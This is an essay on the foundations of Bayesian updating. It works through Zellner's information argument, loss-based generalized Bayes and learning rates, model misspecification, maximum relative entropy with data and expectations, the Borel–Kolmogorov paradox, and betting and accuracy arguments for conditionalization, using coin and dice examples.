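This is Williams's result in another form. If each possibility is a pair of a hypothesis and a data set, then F(P), the sum of the two penalties, is the relative entropy between two distributions over pairs. The first makes the observed data certain and gives the hypotheses the probabilities in P, and the second is the prior. The minimum of F, −log m, is Williams's −log Q(E).

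### Zellner's information-processing rule

Zellner treated the prior and the likelihood as the inputs to inference, and the posterior and the marginal likelihood m as its outputs. He measured the information in each by averaging its logarithm under the candidate posterior P, and looked for the rule that brings output information as close as possible to input information. Output information minus input information is F(P) + log m, which equals D(P, B), so the difference is zero when P is the Bayes posterior B. Zellner called Bayes' rule "100% efficient" because it neither loses nor adds information.

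Jaynes welcomed the result in a comment printed with the paper. He had always justified Bayes' rule by logical consistency, but a prominent opponent had told him that consistency gives no reason to think that conclusions are sensible. He hoped that an argument about information would persuade more people.

The argument depends heavily on how Zellner measures information. Since D(P, B) is never negative, no rule can lose information on his measures. Someone who ignores the ten tosses and keeps her prior ends up with 0.406 more output than input, so she counts as having added information by disregarding evidence. Solomon Kullback, in another comment, recommended the opposite signs. She would then have lost 0.406, which sounds more reasonable, but no rule could add information. With either choice of signs, a rule "neither loses nor adds" information only in the sense that its posterior is the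 Bayesian one.

The statistician José Bernardo objected that the logarithm of a likelihood is not a measure of information, and asked "information about what?" Zellner replied that the logarithm reflects how sharply the likelihood favors some values over others. He also pointed out that if the prior and the data differed in quality, a person could weight them differently, and the best rule would then not be Bayes' rule. So Bayes' rule is efficient only on the assumption that the prior and the data deserve equal weight.

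### Any loss in place of the log-likelihood

The proof never uses the fact that L(h) is a probability. If any loss l(h) replaces −log L(h), the minimum moves to

B(h) = Q(h) e^(−l(h)) / Σ Q(h) e^(−l(h)),

provided that the sum is finite and positive. The identity therefore cannot show that the log-likelihood is the right loss, because a person who used a different loss could cite the same identity for her own posterior.

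Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2016), in *A general framework for updating belief distributions*, built a method on this freedom. A statistician often wants to know only one feature of a population, such as its median, and has no credible model of everything else. The median minimizes average absolute error, so she can put a prior on the median θ and use |θ − x| as the loss for each observation x, without modeling the population.

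They argue for the exponential form from a coherence condition, which requires that updating on two pieces of data in turn give the same posterior as updating on both together. Suppose that a difference d between the losses of two hypotheses multiplies the odds between them by a factor g(d). Two steps with differences d1 and d2 multiply the odds by g(d1) g(d2), and a single step on both pieces of data multiplies them by g(d1 + d2). If these agree, and a larger loss always makes a hypothesis less probable, g must be an exponential, e^(−wd), with w positive. Their full theorem starts from weaker assumptions, including that ruling out some hypotheses before updating gives the same result as ruling them out afterward.

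Coherence also determines which measure of distance from the prior to use. In the coin example, if she replaces relative entropy with the chi-squared distance, "weighted" gets a probability of 0.741 when she updates on all ten tosses together, but 0.734 when she updates on two batches of five, each with four heads. With relative entropy, it gets 0.873 either way.

Coherence does not fix w, which statisticians call the learning rate. It multiplies the loss and so sets how much the data count against the prior. For the coin, with the log-likelihood as the loss, it has these effects:

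| Learning rate | Odds of "weighted" to "fair" | Probability of "weighted" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 1.21 | 0.548 |
| 0.5 | 2.62 | 0.724 |
| 1 | 6.87 | 0.873 |
| 2 | 47.2 | 0.979 |

Every row satisfies the coherence condition. Bissiri and colleagues use a rate of 1 for the log-likelihood, but other losses have no natural scale. For example, the same absolute error is a hundred times larger in centimetres than in metres. They suggest several ways to choose the rate, such as making posterior intervals match confidence intervals. In one example they cluster sixteen southern US states by their Republican vote from 1900 to 1968. Two reasonable settings of their procedure give rates of 0.0036 and 0.0012, which they call "quite stable". But the first rate is three times the second, and tripling the rate cubes the factor by which the data change the odds. In the coin example, that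 would turn a factor of 6.87 into about 325.

### What picks out the log-likelihood

Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reports the usual argument for the log-likelihood, which is that it is the only score that is both proper and local. A score is proper if a forecaster does best on average by stating the true probabilities, and local if it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened. Locality rules out squared error, which is proper but also depends on the probabilities of outcomes that did not occur. For a coin, locality excludes nothing, because the probability of heads fixes the probability of tails.

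A more direct reason to use the log-likelihood is that it can follow from probabilities a person already holds. If she assigns one probability to eight heads in ten if the coin is weighted, and another if it is fair, then with her prior she has a joint distribution over hypotheses and data, and F(P) follows from it. This reason is only as good as her belief in those probabilities. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) show in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* that a loss-based posterior comes from conditioning exactly when the loss, multiplied by the learning rate, is the negative log-likelihood of some model, apart from a term that depends only on the data.

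That model need not be the one she started with. On the coin, a learning rate of 0.5 gives the same posteriors as ordinary conditioning by someone who thinks that a weighted coin lands heads with probability 0.735 and a "fair" one with probability 0.581. If she adds a third hypothesis, that the coin lands heads 20% of the time, no set of chances reproduces the update. (McAlinn and Takanashi also give a shortcut test, which would wrongly reject the case with two hypotheses because it leaves out the data-only term.)

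Where no such model exists, they call the result a decision posterior and interpret it as a set of weights for choosing among actions. Bissiri and colleagues insist that it represents beliefs, but this is hard to square with their use of expected utility theory to justify averaging the loss. Someone who cared only about expected loss would put all her weight on the best hypothesis, so the spread of the posterior comes entirely from the penalty for moving away from the prior. McAlinn and Takanashi derive that penalty from a requirement that independent problems not affect each other, much like Shore and Johnson's system independence. They add that this argument for relative entropy no longer applies where the parts of a problem interact, as in networks.

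### Changing the distance as well

Knoblauch and colleagues go further and let the statistician choose the loss, how to measure distance from the prior, and which distributions to consider. They call the method generalised variational inference when those distributions form a family simple enough to compute with. The three choices respectively relax the assumptions behind Bayes' rule that the model of the data is right, that the prior deserves its full influence, and that exact calculation is feasible.

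It is already common to minimise F over a simple family of distributions. Since F(P) = D(P, B) − log m, and m does not depend on P, the result is the member of the family closest to the true posterior B, as measured by D(P, B). This is ordinary variational inference, and Knoblauch and colleagues argue that it gives the best approximation in any given family. "Best" here means lowest F, a standard that someone who doubts her model or prior has reason to question.

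Replacing relative entropy with another divergence generally makes updating incoherent, as the chi-squared calculation illustrates. But Knoblauch and colleagues report that it improves predictions from Bayesian neural networks and deep Gaussian processes, two flexible kinds of model whose priors people often choose for convenience. Giving up coherence for better predictions is reasonable for someone who will analyse one data set once, but less so for someone who expects to keep updating on new data.

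### When the model is wrong

A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses describes how the data arose. Suppose the drawer holds a fair die and a trick die with only odd faces. One of them is thrown twenty times, and the record shows nineteen odd results and one even result, which is a clerical error. Under the log-likelihood, the even result rules out the trick die, so the fair die gets probability 1.

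A bounded loss avoids this. One example is half the sum of squared differences between a hypothesis's probabilities for odd and even and the result, with 1 for the outcome that occurred and 0 for the other. The trick die has a loss of 1 on the even result and 0 on the others, while the fair die has a loss of 0.25 on every throw, or 5 over the 20 throws. At a learning rate of 1, the trick die gets probability 0.982. Jewson reviews many robust losses like this. Conditioning also works here if the person allows for recording errors. With a 1% chance of misrecording a throw, the odds for the trick die are over 8,000 to 1.

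More data do not correct a misspecified model. Suppose the coin lands heads 70% of the time, but the only hypotheses are still 50% and 80%. The posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smaller relative entropy from the truth, here 80%. After 140 heads in 200 tosses, the odds for 80% are about 50,000 to 1. Bissiri and colleagues interpret such odds as a belief about which hypothesis is closest to the truth, not which is true.

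Even on that reading, the odds are far too high. The 80% hypothesis is closer if the real chance of heads is above 0.661. Suppose a person gives probability 1/2 to a chance above 0.661, spreads the other half evenly below it, and conditions on the tosses. She should then be about 93% sure that 80% is closer, and a learning rate of about 0.24 would have given that answer. Jewson describes the general problem that Bayesian intervals no longer match the real sampling variation when the model is wrong. A single learning rate usually cannot correct this for every parameter at once.

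For prediction, the learning rate helps less. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain that Bayes' rule, with any learning rate, minimises the average loss of the separate hypotheses. It therefore ends up predicting from the single best one. They propose minimising the loss of the averaged prediction instead, so the misfit term becomes −Σ log [Σ P(h) × (probability that h gives to x)], with the outer sum over the observations x. On the coin, these are the probabilities of heads on the next toss when 70% of the tosses so far were heads:

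| Tosses | Bayes' rule | Learning rate 0.1 | Averaged prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.724 | 0.658 | 0.684 |
| 200 | 0.800 | 0.724 | 0.698 |
| 2,000 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.700 |

The lower learning rate only delays the wrong answer. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) reports the same pattern in general. With even moderately large samples, nearly all learning rates predict equally well, so predictive success cannot be used to choose one. However, *Bayesian Latent Space Models for Graphs Are Misspecified* (2026) found that the best learning rate was below 1 on every real network tested. The difference is probably because those models give each member of a network its own position, so the number of unknowns grows with the data.

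McLatchie and colleagues' method settles on weights of 2/3 for the 80% hypothesis and 1/3 for the 50% one, which together predict 0.7. Since neither hypothesis is true, these weights are a means of prediction rather than beliefs about the coin. The method also gives up coherence, because the current posterior and a new toss are not enough to work out the next posterior. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) compares the method with Bayes' rule to test whether the model is wrong.

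A person who could write down a wider model would not need the method here. After 140 heads in 200 tosses, Laplace's rule of succession gives her 141/202, or 0.698, and she can still update one toss at a time. Jewson argues that a better model would remove many of these problems but might be harder to compute or interpret, and could still be wrong. McLatchie and colleagues have in mind cases such as the expansion of the universe, where the standard cosmological model conflicts with direct measurements and nobody yet knows what should replace it.

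## Data and expectations processed together, 2006 to 2026

The methods that grew out of Zellner's argument all learn from data. A person may also want to use an expected value, such as the average loading of the dice a factory makes. Statisticians had usually used Bayes' rule for data and maximum entropy for expected values. In 2006 Caticha and Giffin wrote data as a constraint, so that a single minimisation could use data, expected values or both.

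### Bayes' rule from a joint distribution

Take the drawer with a fair die and a trick die that has only odd faces. A person draws one, throws it and sees an odd number. Before the throw she was uncertain about the result as well as about the die, so the prior has to cover pairs of a die and a result:

| | Odd | Even |
|---|---|---|
| Trick die | 1/2 | 0 |
| Fair die | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The observation gives the "odd" column a total probability of 1 and the "even" column a total of 0. It does not mention which die she drew. In general, let Q(x, θ) be the joint prior for data x and hypothesis θ, and let X be the data she observes. There is one constraint for each possible x, and so one Lagrange multiplier λ(x) for each. Minimising relative entropy gives

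P(x, θ) = Q(x, θ) e^(λ(x)) / Z.

The new factor depends on x but not on θ, so for each x the hypotheses keep their relative probabilities. The factor must be 1/Q(X) for the observed X and zero for every other x. Her new probability for θ is therefore Q(θ given X), which is Bayes' rule. In the drawer example, the factor for "odd" is 4/3, and the probability of the trick die rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If she had only glimpsed the result and given "odd" a probability of 0.9, the same calculation would give Jeffrey's rule and a probability of 0.6 for the trick die.

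Mathematically this is Williams's result, with "the data were X" as the event. The joint prior makes it easier to see what the derivation takes as given. Giffin and Caticha (2007), in *Updating Probabilities with Data and Moments*, acknowledge that calling the likelihood prior information may sound unfamiliar, but its form is known before anyone looks at the data. Everything she learns about the die from the throw was already in the table. Minimising relative entropy does not test whether the table was right. If she had wrongly believed that the trick die had one even face, she would have moved to 5/8 by the same steps.

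### An average and five throws

With both data and an expected value for some function f(θ), the posterior is

P(θ) ∝ Q(θ) × L(θ) × e^(βf(θ)),

where L is the likelihood and β takes whatever value makes the posterior average of f come out right. This is Bayes' rule with one extra factor. Since the average has to hold after the data are in, β depends on the data.

Giffin and Caticha illustrate the formula with a factory whose loaded dice land on two, on average, twice as often as on five. In a simpler example, a factory makes three kinds of die, which land odd with chance 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. A buyer first gives each kind probability 1/3, then learns that the average chance of landing odd over the factory's output is 0.6. She throws her die five times, and it lands odd once.

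| Chance of odd | Average only | Data only | Average, then data | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.181 | 0.716 | 0.593 | 0.072 |
| 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.273 | 0.381 | 0.522 |
| 0.8 | 0.514 | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.406 |
| Expected chance | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The buyer should use the fourth column, which follows the familiar practice of choosing a prior by maximum entropy and then updating it with Bayes' rule. The average describes the factory rather than her particular die, so it should hardly matter to her once she has thrown that die enough times.

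For the last column, Giffin and Caticha imagine a quality control engineer who wants to know about the whole output and throws dice picked at random from it. The average still holds for the output, so they impose both constraints together. I doubt that this example works. Their likelihood uses one θ for all the throws, but the dice differ. If the engineer takes a new die for each throw, every throw lands odd with probability 0.6 whatever the mixture of dice, so he learns nothing new about the mixture and should keep the probabilities in the first column. If he throws one die five times, he learns mostly about that die.

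The last column makes better sense when the expected value comes from someone who has already taken the throws into account. Suppose an inspector has watched the same five throws, has X-rayed the die, and says her expected chance of odd is 0.6. A buyer who defers to her wants a posterior with a mean of 0.6.

### When a new constraint replaces an old one

A fair die, whose mean is 3.5, shows that order can matter. If a person learns that it landed odd and conditions on that, faces 1, 3 and 5 each get probability 1/3 and the mean drops to 3. If she instead requires "odd" and "the mean is 3.5" together, the three faces get probabilities of about 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466, because 5 is the only remaining face above 3.5.

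*Conditionalization as I-projection* (2006), a blog post, discusses this pair of answers, which someone had presented as a conflict between conditioning and maximum entropy. In a comment there, the mathematical physicist John Baez suggests that two questions are "masquerading as one". In the first, a die that you are sure is fair has been thrown once. In the second, somebody tells you that a die that may be unfair averages 3.5 and never shows an even number. In the first question, the average of 3.5 is a consequence of your prior rather than information you received, and conditioning does not preserve every consequence of a prior.

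The post then adds a harder case. You learn that a die averages 5.9 over many throws, and that the next throw is a one or a five. The statements are compatible, because the first is about the die and the second is about one throw. But they cannot both constrain one distribution, since a die that shows only ones and fives cannot average 5.9. Minimum relative entropy gives sensible results if the statements are applied in the order given. The average makes a five more than 14,000 times as probable as a one, and conditioning on the second statement keeps that ratio.

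The order of the two steps also changes the answer for the fair die. Imposing the mean of 3.5 first changes nothing, and "odd" then gives 1/3 each for 1, 3 and 5. Imposing "odd" first and the mean second gives 0.216, 0.318 and 0.466. The order matters because a later update can change an expected value but cannot undo an observation, since it cannot raise the even faces from probability zero. Giffin and Caticha note the same thing about their factory, where taking the data first and the average second gives the "both at once" column.

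When a second constraint arrives, they advise asking whether distributions that satisfy it but violate the first are now acceptable. If so, the first constraint is obsolete, and one updates the current posterior on the second alone. If not, one imposes both. They deny that the dependence on order is a defect, since different sequences of constraints carry different information.

The advice to process constraints together when both hold, and in sequence when the new one replaces the old, is sound, but I think it leaves out retractions. Suppose a friend tells a listener that a die's mean is 4.5, and later that a six has probability 1/6. If both statements hold, a five gets probability 0.44. If the second replaces the first, updating from the current posterior gives a five 0.31. But if the friend was withdrawing the first statement because he had read the wrong line of his notes, the listener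 should go back to the uniform prior and update from there, which gives a five 0.17. Updating in sequence is right when the old constraint was good information about something else. It is wrong for a retraction, because the old constraint still influences the result through the posterior. The listener can't tell the three cases apart from the two numbers or the order in which they arrived.

### Putting the expectation into Bayes' theorem

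Giffin and Caticha consider the reply that Bayes' theorem can already handle all of this, since one can always treat an expected value as the average of a very long series of trials and condition on that average. They grant that this makes entropy unnecessary in principle, but object that the trials are imaginary and prefer to process the expected value as given. Two later papers try to keep Bayes' theorem as the basic rule without imagining any trials.

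Davis (2015), in *Maximum entropy as a consequence of Bayes' theorem in differentiable manifolds*, treats E = "the expectation of f is F" as ordinary evidence about the state u of a system. Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior by P(E given u), so Davis needs to find that function. He first argues that it depends on u only through f(u), which assumes that once you know the exact value of f, learning its expectation tells you nothing more. He then adds an axiom that, for two separate systems, fixing the expected value of f1 + f2 at F1 + F2 is equivalent to fixing the two expected values at F1 and F2 separately. It follows that the slope of log P(E given u), as f varies, is the same for both systems. Since one slope depends only on the state of the first system and the other only on the state of the second, both must be constant. The logarithm is therefore linear in f, and P(E given u) is proportional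 to e^(−λf(u)), a result Davis reaches without maximising anything.

The axiom is hard to accept as it stands. Expected values of 5.5 and 3.5 for two dice add up to 9, but someone told only that the expected total is 9 has no reason to expect those two values. Maximum entropy itself would assign 4.5 to each die. The axiom holds only when F1 and F2 are the values that maximum entropy would assign given only the total.

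Friedman and Shimony's theorem raises a worse difficulty. Davis can derive the exponential form for one message, but the theorem implies that the messages she might have received cannot all have that form unless she was already certain what the expected value would be.

Foley and Scharfenaker use the expectation to restrict the prior rather than treating it as evidence. Their hypotheses are whole frequency distributions, such as the possible compositions of an urn or loadings of a die. The prior weights each hypothesis q that satisfies the constraint by e^(H(q)), where H(q) is the Shannon entropy of q. After N observations with frequencies p, the posterior for q is proportional to e^(H(q) − N D(p, q)). In one application, to the profit rates of firms, they take the constraint from Adam Smith's theory that capital moves towards profitable industries and the data from balance sheets.

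This is conditioning in a space of possible dice, so it involves no paradox, but it need not give the maximum entropy answer. For the earlier die with faces 0, 1 and 2 and a mean of 1.5, weighting the loadings by e^(H) gives face 0 a probability of 0.123. A uniform prior over the loadings gives 0.125, and maximum entropy gives 0.116. The weight varies too little to have much effect, since it is only 3 times as large for a fair three-faced die as for one that always lands the same way.

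With a stronger prior, e^(100H), the answer would be 0.116. But the person would have been almost certain, before hearing about the mean, that the die was fair, because the weight for a fair die would be several hundred million times that of any die with mean 1.5. So the closer this method comes to maximum entropy, the closer it also comes to the certainty that Friedman and Shimony's theorem demands. Foley and Scharfenaker say that their posterior concentrates on the maximum entropy distribution when the system is near statistical equilibrium. That is a reasonable assumption for a gas, but I see no reason to make it for one die in a person's hand.

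Caticha arrives at a similar weighting from the opposite direction. In his 2021 review, he asks how firmly the method rejects distributions that satisfy the constraint but have slightly less than the maximum entropy. By applying the method to the distributions themselves, he derives that each should count in proportion to the exponential of its entropy, with the distributions spaced according to how easily one can tell neighbours apart. When the maximum is not sharp, he calls the resulting average a "more honest update" than the single distribution of highest entropy. For the three-faced die with mean 1.5, the average gives the face 0 a probability of 0.132 instead of 0.116. The method therefore gives two answers for the die, whereas for a gas, whose maximum is sharp, the two would agree.

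### Expected values that nobody knows

All these calculations assume that someone knows the expected value. In *Bayesian Hierarchical Models and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, Brewer (2026) points out that this would be unusual, because an expected value is a property of a probability distribution, not of the world. The common remedy is to treat λ as unknown and give it a prior, like the bell-shaped prior for a die's λ in the earlier example. The result is a mixture of exponential distributions, which is not itself exponential, so maximum entropy might seem to play no further part.

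Brewer shows that it has not. Such a mixture depends on the individual quantities only through the function that was to be constrained, such as their total. It is therefore the distribution closest to the starting one among those that give the total a particular probability distribution. The user has fixed the probability of every possible total, whereas before she fixed only the average total.

For example, with the ten throws recorded as odd or even, a person can start with all sequences equally likely, require each total of odd throws from none to ten to have probability 1/11, and minimise relative entropy. This divides each total's probability equally among its sequences, which is the assignment that led to Laplace's rule of succession. So a person who uses maximum entropy can learn from experience, provided that she puts her uncertainty about the total into the constraint.

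In Brewer's example, a hundred quantities have uniform priors between 0 and 100. Their average then has a bell-shaped prior centred on 50 with a standard deviation of only 2.89, which may be much more confident than anyone intended. Putting a prior on the unknown expected value fixes this. This result is useful to statisticians who use such models without asking what information they encode, though they have to supply that information themselves.

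### Evidence with probability zero

For data on a continuous scale, Caticha and Giffin write the constraint with a delta function, an idealised spike that puts all the probability on the observed value. Any one exact value has prior probability zero, so every distribution with such a spike is infinitely far from the prior in relative entropy, and strictly, minimisation cannot choose among them. Their calculation stands for a limit, and the result depends on how that limit is taken.

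Suppose a person has two loaded dice, with chances θ1 and θ2 of landing odd, and gives each chance an independent uniform distribution from 0 to 1. She learns that the two chances are equal. If she writes this as θ1 − θ2 = 0 and uses the textbook formula for continuous data, the common chance θ is still uniform, and her probability of odd on the next throw is 1/2. If she writes it as θ1/θ2 = 1, θ has a density proportional to θ, and her probability of odd is 2/3. If she instead sets the ratio of the two chances of even to 1, it is 1/3.

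Mathematicians call this the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. The textbook formula in effect conditions on a thin region around the line θ1 = θ2 and lets it shrink. "The difference is below 0.01" describes a strip of constant width, while "the ratio is within 1% of 1" describes a wedge that is narrow near zero and so contains few small values. *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle* (Trésor and Lukashchuk, 2025) also gives the classical version, in which an object is equally likely to be anywhere on the globe and a measurement shows that it lies on a certain meridian. The probability that it is within 30 degrees of the equator is 1/3 if one shrinks a band of constant width around the meridian, and 1/2 if one shrinks a slice between two lines of longitude, which is widest at the equator.

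They propose to add a metric, a rule for measuring the distance between any two possibilities. The procedure is then:

1. Require the average squared distance from the set she has learned about to be at most some small number. (They cap the distance, for technical reasons that do not affect the result.)
2. Minimise relative entropy from the prior under this constraint. The solution is the prior multiplied by e^(−a d²), where d is the distance to the set and a is a constant.
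3. Let the small number go to zero, so that a grows without limit, and take the distribution that the solutions approach.

They prove that, for a given metric, at most one such limit exists, and that it agrees with conditioning whenever the set has positive probability. For ordinary measurements in flat space, the limit gives the textbook formula. For the two dice, it is 1/2 if distance is the plain difference in chances and 2/3 if distance is measured on a logarithmic scale.

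The result therefore depends on the choice of metric, as it depended before on the choice of variable, and they acknowledge this. They argue that the metric should match the instrument. In a simulation, they tracked the orientation of a rigid body, one of whose angles was known almost exactly. The instrument's error in measuring this angle was an angle in space in one version and a number of degrees on a dial in the other. Over 2,000 trials at each noise level, the 90% intervals for a second angle had the right coverage when the analysis used the metric that matched the instrument, but could have the wrong coverage when it used the other metric. At low noise the two analyses agreed.

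They also tried real data on the directions of magnetisation in ancient rocks, where geologists disagree about the right geometry. Metrics that accounted for the sphere predicted held-out measurements better than a flat metric at 7 of 11 sites, with a small average advantage. This is too little to settle the dispute, but it shows that data can inform the choice of metric.

Trésor and Lukashchuk cite earlier work by Mosegaard and Tarantola, who condition on all points within a small distance of the set and let the distance shrink. With the same metric, that limit also selects a single posterior, without using relative entropy. The newer procedure has the advantage that each stage has a smooth formula that standard software can sample from. For the person with two dice, the simplest approach is to ask how she learned that the chances were equal. If an inspector would have said so whenever they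 differed by less than 0.01, she can condition on that event, which has positive probability, and the paradox does not arise. A metric is a compact substitute for knowing how she would have been told.

### How far the method is universal

Giffin and Caticha conclude that anything one can do with Bayes "can also be done with ME" (maximum relative entropy), and that ME can use information that Bayes alone cannot. Caticha compares the method to mechanics, where one law of motion applies to every system and systems differ in their initial conditions and forces. Likewise, one formula applies to every inference, and inferences differ in their priors and constraints.

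The comparison is fair, but I think it also shows where the method is weaker than mechanics. A physicist can measure the stiffness of a spring with one weight and use it to predict the motion of another. Constraints in statistical mechanics pass a similar test, because fixing the expected energy works for many gases. A person with one die and a friend's remark about its mean has no such test. Caticha says that a rational agent has to judge whether to accept a piece of information before using it, and that false information still counts if she accepts it, so the method applies only after that judgement.

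Caticha's 2012 paper on pitfalls applies the point to Friedman and Shimony's theorem. Someone wholly ignorant of a die with faces 1, 2 and 3 gives each face a probability of 1/3. If she instead reasons that the mean must have some value, spreads her probability evenly over the possible values from 1 to 3, and averages the corresponding maximum entropy distributions, face 2 gets only 0.236. Caticha replies that someone who reasons this way is not ignorant. She has assumed that the mean, rather than some other function of the faces, is the quantity that matters for this die, which amounts to believing that the die is biased against 2. If the faces were relabelled, the same reasoning could give a different face the lower probability. If nothing singles out the mean, she should ignore it and keep 1/3 for each face.

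This is a good diagnosis of the averaged distribution, but it does not help someone who expects to be told the mean. Caticha also holds that someone who knows an expected value should use it, even with no idea whether it is relevant. This gives her the same problem as the person who knew that her friend would announce a mean of 2.5 or 4.5. To avoid it, she has to decide today whether the friend's choice to report a mean would suggest that the die is loaded from one end to the other. If it would, her prior has to include that choice.

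## Arguments that a rational person must condition, 2006 to 2020

Much of the support for minimum relative entropy updating comes from its agreement with conditioning, and that support is no stronger than the case for conditioning itself. Williams's derivation cannot make that case, because someone who doubts conditioning has no more reason to trust relative entropy. Philosophers have therefore looked for arguments that do not rely on relative entropy. The older ones concern consistency and betting, and most since 2006 concern accuracy.

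### Consistency and betting

In 1946 the physicist Richard Cox asked what rules degrees of plausibility must obey if they are real numbers and respect ordinary logic. He assumed that the plausibility of "A and B" is some function F of the plausibility of B and the plausibility of A given B. Grouping "A and B and C" in two different ways must give the same result, so F(F(x, y), z) = F(x, F(y, z)). If F is smooth enough, plausibilities can be rescaled so that F is multiplication. A similar argument shows that the probabilities of A and "not A" add up to 1. Jaynes built his textbook on this result and treated probability as an extension of logic to incomplete information. Costa (2025), in *From Hume to Jaynes*, takes the same view and calls Bayes' theorem a consistency condition on rational updating.

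Cox's theorem relates the plausibilities a person assigns under different suppositions, but it does not close the gap Hacking noticed between Bayes' theorem and Bayes' rule. To close it, Jaynes has to assume that the plausibilities she assigned under a supposition remain right once she knows the supposition is true.

The betting argument is meant to close the same gap. In his 1997 introduction to *Why conditionalize?*, the philosopher David Lewis recalls writing up the argument as a course handout in 1972 because he thought it was well known but could not find it in print. He showed the handout to Paul Teller, who published the argument in 1973 and credited Lewis.

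Suppose a person thinks a die is fair, but plans to give face 1 probability 1/2, and faces 3 and 5 probability 1/4 each, if she learns that it landed odd. A bookmaker who knows this trades with her at prices she considers fair. Before the throw, she sells him a ticket for $20 that pays $120 if the die shows 1, and buys a ticket from him for $30 that pays $60 if it lands odd. If she learns that it landed odd, she buys the first ticket back for $60, half of $120.

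| | Even | Odd |
|---|---|---|
| Sells the "face 1" ticket | +$20 | +$20 |
| Buys the "odd" ticket | −$30 | −$30 |
| Collects on the "odd" ticket | $0 | +$60 |
| Buys back the "face 1" ticket | $0 | −$60 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

The loss is the probability of the evidence, times the gap between her planned and conditional probabilities, times the stake, which is 1/2 × 1/6 × $120 = $10. If her planned probability had been too low instead of too high, the bookmaker would have reversed every trade. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, works through a similar set of three wagers that costs the bettor two cents in every case. No such scheme works against someone who plans to condition. Under her prior, every bet she would accept now or later has an expected value of zero, so her total cannot be negative in every outcome.

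The bookmaker must know the woman's plan to guarantee her loss. *Dutch book arguments and consistency* points out that a person who has no rule, and settles on new probabilities when the news arrives, is not open to a sure loss. If the woman had moved to 1/4 for face 1, she would have bought the ticket back for $30 and finished $20 ahead. So the argument counts against planning to do something other than condition, but not against doing so without a plan.

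A more serious worry is that similar bets support conclusions nobody accepts. According to the Reflection Principle, a person's present probability for A, supposing that her future probability for A will be r, should be r. Suppose she knows that a drug will make her certain tomorrow that a fair die will land on six. The principle requires her to be certain of this today, and a bookmaker who knows about the drug can exploit her if she is not. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* discusses a test by the philosopher Rachael Briggs that is supposed to separate the good arguments of this kind from the bad ones, and rejects it because it makes the standard for coherence too demanding.

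Williamson goes further and argues that bets over time can guarantee a loss for anyone who changes her degrees of belief at all. His example is a juror who knows the prosecution is too competent to present evidence against its own case, so her probability of guilt will stay the same or rise, without reaching 1. A bookmaker can buy a ticket on guilt from her now and, if her probability rises, sell it back to her at the higher price.

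A juror who conditions cannot think that the prosecution's evidence might raise her probability of guilt but could never lower it. Her probability today must be the average of the probabilities she might have tomorrow, so if none of those is lower than today's, she must be certain that none is higher. Prosecution evidence can in fact lower her probability of guilt. If a competent prosecutor presents only a weak witness, she should suspect that he has nothing better and become less confident.

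### Expected accuracy

Leitgeb and Pettigrew object to justifying conditioning by appeal to bets or entropy, because a person who cared only about the truth would accept a sure loss of money, or an opinion that went beyond her evidence, if she expected that to make her beliefs more accurate. One measure of accuracy is squared error, also called the Brier score. For a die, it is the sum of the squared differences between each face's probability and its truth value, which is 1 for the face that came up and 0 for the others. A lower score means greater accuracy.

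The measure must be strictly proper, which means that anyone with coherent probabilities expects her own to score better than any others. Absolute error is not strictly proper. Someone who assigns probability 0.7 to "odd" but reports x expects an absolute error of 0.7(1 − x) + 0.3x, or 0.7 − 0.4x, so she would expect to do best by reporting probability 1.

In 2006 the philosophers Hilary Greaves and David Wallace used strictly proper measures to argue for conditioning. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, set out their framework. A person with prior Q knows that she will learn which cell of a partition E1 to En is true. Her plan assigns a distribution Ri to each cell. If I(Ri, x) is the inaccuracy of Ri when x is the truth, the inaccuracy she expects from the plan is

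Σ Q(Ei) × [Σ Q(x given Ei) × I(Ri, x)],

where the outer sum runs over the cells and the inner one over the possibilities in the cell. The expression in brackets is the inaccuracy that someone with the conditioned probabilities would expect from Ri. By strict propriety it is lowest when Ri is the conditioned distribution, and only then. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* uses the same idea for a single piece of evidence.

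For a fair die that lands odd, conditioning has a squared error of 0.667 whichever odd face came up. A plan that puts 1/2 on face 1 and 1/4 each on faces 3 and 5 has an error of 0.375 if the face is 1 and 0.875 if it is 3 or 5, which averages 0.708. Keeping the prior of 1/6 on every face has an error of 0.833. Peter Brown had made the same calculation in 1976 with practical utility instead of accuracy, and concluded that a person who plans to condition expects to make the best choices later.

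As Leitgeb and Pettigrew describe it, Greaves and Wallace ruled out any measure on which a person who conditions would expect some other update to have done better, on the ground that conditioning is at least one rational way to update. Leitgeb and Pettigrew thought this reasoning might beg the question. Strict propriety is easier to accept on other grounds, since a person using a measure without it would abandon her opinion before any evidence came in.

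Expected accuracy also depends on the prior. Judged by her own prior, the person who planned to move to 1/2 chose a poor plan, but if the die shows 1, she ends up more accurate than someone who conditioned. Pettigrew and Briggs wanted to show something stronger, that her beliefs are inconsistent.

### Accuracy whatever happens

Pettigrew and Briggs score a pair made up of a person's present probabilities and her plan, by adding the inaccuracy of the two. They prove that for every pair in which the plan is not to condition, some pair with a plan to condition is more accurate in every possible case. For the person with the fair-die prior, who plans to condition if she learns "even" but not if she learns "odd", one such alternative starts with probability 0.216 for face 1, 0.134 each for 3 and 5, and 0.172 for each even face. It then conditions, which gives face 1 probability 0.446 after "odd".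 The total squared errors are:

| Face that comes up | Her prior and plan | The alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.208 | 1.199 |
| 3 or 5 | 1.708 | 1.702 |
| Even | 1.500 | 1.494 |

The improvement is tiny, but she gets it whatever happens. The alternative changes her prior as well as her plan. If she kept the fair-die prior and planned to condition on it, her total would be 1.5 for every face, which is worse than her current 1.208 if the die shows 1. So the theorem shows that she should not combine her prior with her plan, but it does not show which to give up.

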